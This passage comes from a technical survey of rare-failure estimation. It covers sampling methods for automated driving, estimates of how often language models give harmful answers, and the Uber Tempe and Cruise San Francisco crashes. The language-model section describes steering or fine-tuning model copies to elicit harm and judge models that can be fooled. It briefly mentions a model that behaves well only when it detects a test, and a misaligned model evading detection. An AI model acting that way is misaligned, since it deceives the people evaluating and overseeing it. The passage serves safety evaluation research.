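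Tilting makes failures more common only if the average of $e^{\beta S}$ is higher over failures than over safe runs. If failures have a probability of one in a million and every failure scores at least one point more than every safe run, at least 2 per cent of the tilted draws fail with $\beta = 10$ and at least 99.8 per cent with $\beta = 20$.

When the system is deterministic, the input fixes the run, so tilting the joint distribution is the same as tilting the inputs alone. The paper calls this optimal importance sampling. It is optimal in that it stays close to the original distribution, but it usually differs from the ideal proposal, under which all failures have equal weight. For example, if a standard normal disturbance $X$ causes a failure when it exceeds 4, and $S = X$, tilting moves the centre of the distribution to $\beta$. With $\beta = 4$, this is the efficient proposal from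 the earlier example. With $\beta = 20$, practically every draw is a failure, but nearly all draws lie between 17 and 23, while fewer than 1% of real failures exceed 5.

Tilting approaches the ideal proposal if all failures have the same score, all safe runs score lower, and $\beta$ grows without limit. The smooth penalty in neural bridge sampling meets the conditions on scores because it gives no extra weight to worse failures. DiffTilt's score keeps rising as violations get worse, so a large $\beta$ favours extreme failures. DiffTilt also stops at the first failure, so for now it is a falsification method.

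DiffTilt's results as a falsifier were mixed. On a line of five cars that must keep their distance, it found a violation of one requirement in every trial, after 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with 110 for FReaK, the strong tool from the falsification competition. On the automatic transmission, it found no violation of the speed limit or of two of the four gear requirements. Gears change in jumps, so many inputs have the same robustness and the score does little to guide the search. The simulation counts leave out the 4,000 example runs used to train the diffusion model. FReaK needed only about 350 simulations on average for all six requirements on the line of cars, so DiffTilt would have to reuse its model on many more requirements to make up for the training runs.

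### Checking a sampler against real failures

Delecki and colleagues compared 1,000 failures generated by each method with about 1,000 real failures found by direct sampling. They measured coverage and density, both of which use a neighbourhood around each real failure, reaching to the fifth-nearest other real failure. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. Density is the average number of neighbourhoods that contain each generated failure, divided by five, so it is low if the generated failures look unrealistic. On the two-dimensional problem, DiFS had a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 1.00. The cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing had coverage below 0.5 on the problems with several separate kinds of failure.

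Neither measure detects wrong proportions well. Suppose a pendulum falls left in 900 of 1,000 real failures and right in the other 100, while a sampler produces 500 of each. If the sampled falls in each direction look realistic, the density is still about 1, and the coverage is about 90 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for a perfect sampler. An engineer could easily miss the difference and greatly overestimate the benefit of preventing falls to the right.

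The comparison also requires real failures. Collecting them for the lunar lander took 2 billion simulations and 520 days of computing. For the truck, direct sampling took about 47 seconds per run and produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Even at the highest failure rate consistent with that result, collecting 1,000 failures would take about a year on the same equipment.

Without real failures, testers can still make partial checks. If they can calculate how likely the sampler is to produce each failure, they can compare this with the failure's likelihood under the disturbance model. The ratio should be the same for every failure, and importance weights can correct for any differences. As with importance sampling, this check cannot reveal a kind of failure that the sampler never produces. A second search method may find the missing kind, although both methods can miss the same one.

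### Rare kinds of failure and irrelevant variety

Even a perfect sampler may not show engineers every kind of failure they care about. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended DiFS to a crossroads where another car could arrive from any of four directions. They set the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of failures, so the failure rates do not describe real cars. Direct sampling gave a rate of 1 in 1,300 when the other car came from the north and 1 in 690,000 when it came from the south. If all four directions are equally common, 87 per cent of failures involve a car from the north and one in 600 involves a car from the south.

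In related work, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, first tried to train one model for all four directions. Northern failures dominated the training data and the model failed to capture the others, so they trained a separate model for each direction. Separate models make rare failures easy to study, but the engineers then need the four failure rates to combine the results in the right proportions. A car can also use the models to generate possible failures as it approaches the junction, and choose its speed to stay clear of them. In simulation, this reduced collisions and delays compared with the Intelligent Driver Model.

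Diversity measures can also reward differences that have nothing to do with why a system failed. Suppose each run has 100 random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1, and only ten of them affect the outcome. Two failures with the same cause typically lie about 14.1 apart. If two failures have causes that shift those ten disturbances by one standard deviation in opposite directions, they typically lie about 15.5 apart, so most of the measured diversity is still irrelevant noise. Delecki and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the resulting motions instead of the disturbances, but the same mistake can still make two cars collide at many different points in a junction.

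Descriptions of the causes may be more useful than distances. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, proposes generating formulas in signal temporal logic that describe which disturbances produce a failure. Engineers can also group failures by the repair that fixes them. They change the software, replay the stored failures, and count all those that the change prevents as one problem, even if the collisions differ.

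## Language models: estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

The methods used for driving and flight need several changes before they apply to text, because harmful answers from a language model are much harder to identify than collisions, which a tester can detect from the positions of the two vehicles.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The model is the system under test, and the disturbances are these random draws and the prompts that people send. Both are discrete, so while a tester can make a simulated turn slightly tighter, changing one word of a prompt may change its whole meaning. There is also no miss distance, because one refusal is not measurably closer to harm than another.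 Testers usually use a second language model, called the judge, to classify which answers are failures. The disturbance model is also poorly known, because prompts vary widely and hostile users adapt theirs to whatever works.

Very rare failures matter because people use language models so heavily. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer would give one harmful answer a day on average if it received a million queries a day.

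If prompts $c$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the failure probability is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[Q(c)\big], \qquad Q(c) = P(\text{harmful answer} \mid c).$$

Researchers have mostly studied the two sources of randomness separately. Some draw random prompts and make the model always pick the top-scoring token, so $Q(c)$ is either 0 or 1. Others fix one prompt and estimate its $Q(c)$.

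### Random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew random prompts for small language models with one, two or four layers. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, with each token drawn independently. They counted a failure whenever the model's next token was a specific one they had picked in advance, so they needed no judge.

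They ran about 4.3 billion prompts for each model and distribution to establish the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would usually find no failures.

One group of methods was importance sampling over prompts. The target token's logit, $M_t$, can replace the missing safety measure, because it rises as the model gets closer to choosing that token. The proposal is

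$$q(\mathbf{x}) \propto p(\mathbf{x})\, e^{M_t(\mathbf{x})/T},$$

where $T$ sets how strongly the search favours high logits. This is exponential tilting with the logit as the score. Wu and Hilton sampled from it with a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time. They also tried a simpler proposal that keeps the tokens independent and adjusts the probability of each according to its average effect on the logit. The simpler proposal cannot represent a failure that depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same.

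The other group extrapolates from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without having to find a failing prompt. The main method splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines the parts from different runs. Suppose the model outputs the target token whenever $a + b$ exceeds 6, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal variables. The probability of this is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, so a thousand runs will probably contain no failure. But pairing every $a$ with every $b$ from those runs gives a million combinations, about 11 of which exceed 6 on average. However, uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If $b$ is never large when $a$ is large, the combinations include failures that the model cannot produce.

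Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $\hat{P}$ of a true probability $P$ by the loss

$$\frac{P}{\hat{P}} - \ln\frac{P}{\hat{P}} - 1,$$

which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives the average over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
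| Normal curve fitted to the gap between logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, and the Markov chain version had the advantage on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Even so, a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or four times too low. The losses also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. They made this adjustment because an estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

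Recombining activations worked better with more runs, but its loss levelled off higher than importance sampling's, so the independence assumption was limiting it. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find at least one failing prompt. Their example is a program that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate, at about $2^{-256}$. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test might pose a similar problem.

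The experiment differs greatly from real use. The tokens in real prompts are not independent, and a developer worried about a single token could block it. Harm usually requires a long answer or a series of actions.

### Splitting, and how to score an estimate

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied multilevel splitting to the same models and target tokens. Its safety measure is the gap between the target token's logit and the highest other logit. Its Markov chain changes the activations just before the model's final layer rather than the prompt. These activations are continuous, so they can change by small amounts.

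The chain requires an estimate of how likely each activation is, so Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts. They chose one with heavier tails than the normal distribution, which typically cut the loss by a factor of about five in tuning. The coordinates are still independent in the fitted distribution, and the method badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens where the fitted tails did not match the real ones. The chain may also reach activations that no prompt can produce.

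They also replaced the loss function. A proper scoring rule is a loss that gives an estimator no incentive to report anything other than its honest best estimate. Wu and Hilton's loss is one, but it is infinite at zero. Parulekar and Liu propose

$$L = P^{\alpha - 2} \int_{P}^{\hat{P}} (t - P)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt .$$

A small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes overestimates relative to underestimates. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this is Wu and Hilton's loss. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss is about 3 whether the estimate is ten times too high or ten times too low.

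The best method depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, recombined activations beat splitting, because they tend to overestimate and this loss penalizes underestimates more. A tester who relied on these overestimates for caution would get an uneven safety margin, because they were largest for the rarest tokens. It seems better to start from the less biased estimate and add an explicit margin.

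Importance sampling did badly under the new loss partly because it often returned zero for the rarest tokens. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and the main value of $\varepsilon$, the loss for an estimate of zero is about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu report that the rankings remained stable when they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude.

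The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a relative error of 48 per cent. This error is small compared with the estimators' errors, which varied much more from token to token, but it adds noise to any comparison on the rarest tokens.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a given prompt are harmful. They tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, and a judge model scored each answer. When the models always picked the most likely token, the judge found harmful answers for 0.3 to 16.6 per cent of the requests, depending on the model. When each model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to every request, the judge found at least one harmful answer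 for 17.9 to 99.5 per cent of the requests. A test with one answer per prompt can therefore miss most of the prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers.

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues used a modified copy of the model as the proposal. They shifted the copy's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change with importance weights. Each token has a ratio, the original model's probability for that token divided by the copy's, and an answer's weight is the product of these ratios, so small mismatches accumulate over a long answer. To limit this, the method can use the copy for only the first tokens and the original for the rest, whose ratios are all 1. It can also mix some of the original's probabilities into the copy's at every token. The researchers chose these settings with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the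 requests.

The method's estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with direct-sampling estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for two milder faults, inventing facts and flattering the user, and the reduction was largest where the fault was rarest. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot use it on a model available only through a company's servers.

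The check against direct sampling is weak for the rarest failures. Finding one harmful answer in 10,000 is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with any probability between 2.5 and 560 in a million. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, where importance sampling is most needed. Some published estimates, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, are far too low for 10,000 answers to confirm.

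### Proposals that miss part of the event

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish independently. They also started from a modified copy of the model, but trained the copy's weights instead of shifting its activations, which allows more complicated changes.

They split the variance of the estimate into two parts. If $r$ is the share of the copy's answers in which the event occurs, the squared relative error after $N$ answers is

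$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1 - r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term is large when the copy rarely produces the event. In the second term, $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the copy raises the probabilities of the different ways the event can happen. It is zero if the copy raises them all by the same factor.

Suppose the original model can produce a harmful answer in two wordings, each with a probability of one in 2 million. One copy produces each wording a quarter of the time, so $r = 0.5$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, and 100 answers give a relative error of 10 per cent. Another copy produces the first wording half the time and the second once in 10 million answers. It still gives a harmful answer half the time, but $\chi^2$ is now about 1.25 million, and a relative error of 10 per cent takes 250 million answers. Sampling directly from the original model would take only 100 million. As in the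 earlier example with two tails, a tester who drew a thousand answers from this copy would almost certainly report about half the true probability.

Training can easily produce such a copy, because the event is too rare to guide it at first. Yang and colleagues therefore use a separate signal that is easy to compute and tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that an AI agent obtains extra permissions and deletes important data, the signal might be high for any run with a delete command. It matters little if the signal is also high for many harmless runs, but if it misses some of the ways the event can occur, the copy may hardly ever produce them. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and the program adjusts the penalty's strength according to how uneven the observed weights are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty cannot recover kinds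 of event that the signal misses, and that the observed weights cannot prove that nothing is missing.

They tested more than 300 events on two models, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the group of events that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, even after accounting for training. On the smaller model, 128 answers per estimate were enough to keep 95 per cent of repeated estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average over the events rarer than one in 10 million. That is impressive for so few answers, but a developer could not use such an estimate to tell whether a one-in-a-million limit had been met or missed by a factor of ten.

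### From tested prompts to deployment

A developer also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They take the risk $Q(c)$ of each prompt in a small test, fit a curve to how the highest risks grow with the number of prompts, and extend the curve to the larger number of prompts expected in deployment.

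Suppose that one tested prompt in ten has a risk above one in a million, one in a hundred has a risk above one in 100,000, and one in a thousand has a risk above one in 10,000. If this pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a risk of about 10 per cent. But if a tester estimates the slope from the ten worst prompts, the estimate will have a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32 per cent. Over a thousandfold extrapolation, that error changes the predicted risk by a factor of about nine in either direction. The pattern must also break down eventually, because it would give the worst of 100 million prompts a risk above 100 per cent.

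Angell and colleagues point to another source of error. Jones and colleagues found that repeated sampling took too much compute, so they used the probability of a fixed, hand-written answer in place of $Q(c)$. This probability may be far lower than $Q(c)$, because a model can express the same harmful content in many other ways. Importance sampling could instead estimate $Q(c)$ itself with less compute than repeated sampling.

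With such estimates, Angell and colleagues calculated the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts has a risk above $\tau$:

$$1 - F(\tau)^n,$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a risk of at most $\tau$. If one prompt in a thousand exceeds the limit, the chance is 63 per cent for a thousand new prompts. They tested this on 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, using 30 per cent of the rewordings to estimate $F$ and the rest as new prompts. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. The test therefore concerned new wordings of familiar requests, which is much easier than predicting the risk of new requests. And because $F$ comes directly from the tested prompts, the formula gives no chance at all of a risk higher than the worst one already seen.

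Rewording a request without changing its meaning often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of the request in general.

### An assumed share of hostile users

*SCARCE* estimates the failure probability for a whole population of users. It assumes that a share $\eta$ of them are hostile and that the others contribute almost nothing:

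$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \eta \, P(\text{failure} \mid \text{hostile user}).$$

In its tests, hostile users succeeded between 5 and 25 per cent of the time at each turn of a conversation. If one user in a thousand is hostile, the failure probability is between one in 20,000 and one in 4,000 per turn.

The method uses splitting, and it learns its safety measure from examples. It takes the internal activations of the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, as the judge reads an answer. It compresses these 4,096 numbers to 64 and scores the answer by its position along the direction in which they vary most. A high score does not always mean that the judge would call the answer harmful, so the method applies a correction:

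$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{high score}) \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of high-scoring answers that the judge calls harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that score highly.

The estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6 per cent on average. The references were uncertain by about 28 per cent, so the test shows good agreement but cannot establish an accuracy of 2.6 per cent. The correction depends on the kind of attack. When the researchers applied the old correction to a different kind, the error was about 42 per cent. It fell to 2.9 per cent after they remeasured precision and recall, which required labelled examples of the new attacks.

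This problem may not need a rare-event method. If hostile users succeed 10 per cent of the time, a tester can measure that rate to within 10 per cent of its value from 900 simulated attacks, then multiply it by $\eta$, the share of users who are hostile. The result is small only because $\eta$ is assumed to be small. It also depends on the failure rate assumed for ordinary users. If one in a thousand users is hostile and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, failures in one in 10,000 ordinary conversations would double the total.

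### When the judge is wrong

More sampling cannot correct a judge's mistakes. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the probability that it flags an answer is

$$P_{\text{flag}} = sP + f(1 - P).$$

Suppose that one answer in a million is harmful, and that the judge flags 90 per cent of harmful answers but also wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. In a million answers it flags about 1,001, of which on average 0.9 are harmful. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is therefore about a thousand times too high, and importance sampling with the same judge would converge on the same wrong number.

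In principle, the tester can correct for this by solving for the true probability:

$$P = \frac{P_{\text{flag}} - f}{s - f}.$$

But an error of 1 per cent in $f$ would change the estimate of $P$ by about one in 100,000, which is ten times the true probability. To measure $f$ precisely enough to bring the error in $P$ down to about 10 per cent, people would have to check around 100 billion harmless answers.

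Checking only the answers that the judge flags is much less work, but people would still have to read about 111,000 of them to find 100 harmful ones. A second judge with the same error rates would reduce that number to about 220 if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. In every million answers, both judges would flag an average of 0.81 harmful answers and one harmless one. Two language models trained on similar text will probably share many mistakes, so the reduction would be smaller.

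Judge error could explain part of the rise that Angell and colleagues found when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer from a perfectly safe model for 63 per cent of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the model with the fewest failures, the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9 per cent of requests. If its false alarm rate was the same for every model, that rate was at most about one in 50,000. False alarms would then explain at most about 18 percentage points of the 74 per cent of requests for which the judge flagged an answer from Llama-3.1-8B. But they could still make up most of the estimated risk for any request whose estimate is below one in 50,000.

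Judges can also miss harmful answers, which makes the estimate too low. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. Checking only the flagged answers would not reveal these misses, so people would also have to check answers the judge passed.

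## Two automated-car crashes: events the developers had not provided for

Every failure probability calculated so far depends on a specification, a disturbance model and, usually, a simulator. If one of these leaves something out, running more simulations will not reveal the omission. Investigators described two crashes, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, in enough detail to ask whether the fault lay in the specification, the disturbance model, the simulator or the driving system itself.

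### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The official account, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the system classified the woman as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour:

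| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
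| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions, which showed that the woman was moving across the road. The software also did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

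The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over, but she had been looking down towards her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. Avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften an impact. After the one-second delay, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

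By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. Police estimated that the car could brake at 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. With a delay of a fifth of a second, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 miles per hour. The braking rules therefore mattered a great deal, even after the system had failed to recognise a pedestrian.

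Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

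The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) contains two reports the company commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise told regulators.

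Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

A human driver would not have done what the car did next:

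1. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used to locate collisions could see only the woman's raised leg. The system had the wrong position for her and concluded that the collision was on the car's side.
2. For a side collision of this kind, its rules called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the system to reject that position.
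4. After a momentary stop, the car pulled forward at up to 7.7 miles per hour and dragged the woman about 20 feet.
5. It stopped again because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It also did not attribute the dragging to the system's intermittent classification of the woman, because after a collision the system treated all objects except vehicles the same way as pedestrians. A better classifier might have helped in Tempe, but in San Francisco the system needed to determine where the woman was.

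The public evidence about this crash is less independent than the evidence about Tempe. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its report is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash independently, but mostly from the same two reports.

### Which part was wrong

| Part of the validation problem | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| System | Established: it discarded earlier positions and did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Established: it misjudged where the impact occurred and relied on an incorrect map |
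| Specification | Established: the car followed its braking rules. Inferred: the rules were wrong | Established: the car followed its rule for side collisions. Inferred: the rule needed an exception for a person who might be under the car |
| Disturbance model | Established: operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks. Not established: whether Uber simulated them | Established: the system did not consider that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian. Not established: whether Cruise simulated such cases |
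| Simulator | No evidence that it contributed | No evidence that it contributed |

In both crashes, the designers had specified part of the harmful behaviour. Uber's software would have passed a test against its braking rules. This is the gap between verification and validation that Boehm's two questions describe.

The disturbance model is harder to judge. The assumptions about pedestrian behavior in Uber's software are separate from those a tester makes. But if the tester had copied Uber's assumptions, no simulated pedestrian would have crossed outside a crosswalk, and no search would have found this failure.

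The Tempe system also included a human operator. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators in autumn 2017, and by February 2018 its occasional video checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The operator in the crash spent 34 per cent of her driving time looking down. Simulating the system with an attentive operator would have been the same mistake as simulating ACAS X with pilots who all obeyed its advisories.

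Several of the search methods described earlier would probably have missed the dragging in San Francisco even with a good simulator. Adaptive stress testing ends a run at the first collision, so it would not have simulated what the car did afterwards. The crash also required two people to behave unusually, the pedestrian by crossing against the signal and the Nissan's driver by not braking. The search that Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer ran at a T-junction let only one driver deviate at a time.

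### What an omitted event does to an estimate

Suppose simulations give a crash rate of $10^{-8}$ per mile, but events missing from the disturbance model occur at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per mile and lead to a crash with probability $c$. The true crash rate is then

$$r = 10^{-8} + 10^{-6}\,c .$$

If every missing event leads to a crash, the true crash rate is 101 times the simulated rate. If one in ten does, it is 11 times the simulated rate, and if one in a hundred does, it is twice the simulated rate. The missing events add less than a tenth to the estimate only if fewer than one in a thousand leads to a crash. The tester has not measured this fraction, because the simulations did not contain the events.

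Road testing can bound how often such events occur, but only slowly. By the rule for clean miles, it takes 3 million miles without such an event to exclude a rate of $10^{-6}$ per mile with 95 per cent confidence, and 300 million to exclude $10^{-8}$. According to Cruise, the San Francisco crash was its first with a pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Five million miles without a pedestrian injury exclude only rates above about 0.6 per million miles.

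### How well simulated results carry over

A simulator can also be wrong about events it does include. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated tests with track tests of a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. In each test, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. A run failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

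About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated runs failed. Fremont and colleagues chose seven of the simulated cases and repeated them on the track with a dummy:

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but close to cases that failed | 10 | 1 |
| Passed comfortably | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5 per cent of the simulated failures recurred, as did 93.3 per cent of the simulated passes. One of the five recurring failures ended in a collision, after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the one simulated pass that failed on the track, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

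This is good evidence that simulation can pick out tests worth running on a track, where setup alone took eight people half a day. It is weaker evidence about the exact shares. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be 24 to 91 per cent for failures and 68 to 99.8 per cent for passes.

The 93.3 per cent is also less reassuring than it looks, because simulated passes far outnumber simulated failures. If these shares held across the whole scenario, 1.3 per cent of all real runs would be unsafe runs that had failed in simulation, and 6.5 per cent would be unsafe runs that had passed. The real failure rate would be nearly four times the simulated one, and five in six unsafe runs would come from cases that had passed in simulation. The true figures are probably better, since Fremont and colleagues chose most of the passing cases to be close to failures.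 But 15 runs are too few to establish how often a simulator's passes are wrong, which a tester needs to know when using it to estimate a failure rate.

Newer studies suggest that sensors are the main difficulty in simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation, simulation with a physical vehicle in the loop, mixed reality and real driving. Differences in what the car perceived changed its behaviour more than differences in how it carried out commands, and only mixed reality reproduced the real failures. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, similarly said that a simulator may be good enough for testing a planner but not for testing perception.

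*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, warns that false alarms, meaning failures that occur only in simulation, lead engineers to work on flaws in the simulator instead of flaws in the car.

### Checking the models against data

Engineers can check a simulator by replaying real runs in it. Fremont and colleagues did this for four track runs, simulating each one five times with the timings measured on the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in position or time. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1 to 4.

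With a limit on this deviation, an engineer could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road. If the car's real position can differ from its simulated one by up to 5 metres, the car must stay at least 7.5 metres from the pedestrian in simulation to guarantee 2.5 metres on the road. None of the seven simulated cases met that standard, and Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for guarantees.

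For a disturbance model, the usual check is to compare it with data that its developers did not use to build it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the new data, $F_n$, and that of the model, $F$:

$$D = \sup_x \left| F_n(x) - F(x) \right| .$$

If the model is correct, $D$ exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ only 5 per cent of the time. With 10,000 observations, this threshold is 1.4 percentage points. Suppose one braking manoeuvre in a thousand is an emergency stop and the model contains none. The omission changes the distribution by only 0.1 percentage points, so the model will usually pass the test.

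Engineers therefore have to check rare events separately. The easiest errors to find are zero probabilities given to events that can happen, because one reliable observation of such an event refutes the model. In the 2021 motorway model of Feng and colleagues, no vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, so a single reliable record of harder braking would refute it.

The same check would have worked for Uber's assumption about pedestrians. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The NTSB reports that operators met people crossing away from crosswalks, "routinely" according to one passage and "occasionally" according to another. Either frequency would have been enough to expose the assumption. A log kept by the car can omit or mislabel what the car failed to recognise, so people also have to review some of the raw video.

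### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It divides scenarios into four categories by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, developers should make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, and search for unknown hazardous ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

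Uber knew that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk and trained its operators to watch for them, so a process that required engineers to deal with each known hazard could well have caught the problem. The San Francisco sequence was more likely an unknown hazard, though the reports do not establish this. A developer can search for such sequences but can't list the ones it hasn't found.

It is possible to estimate how often new kinds of event will appear. The Good–Turing method, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as

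$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of events seen}} .$$

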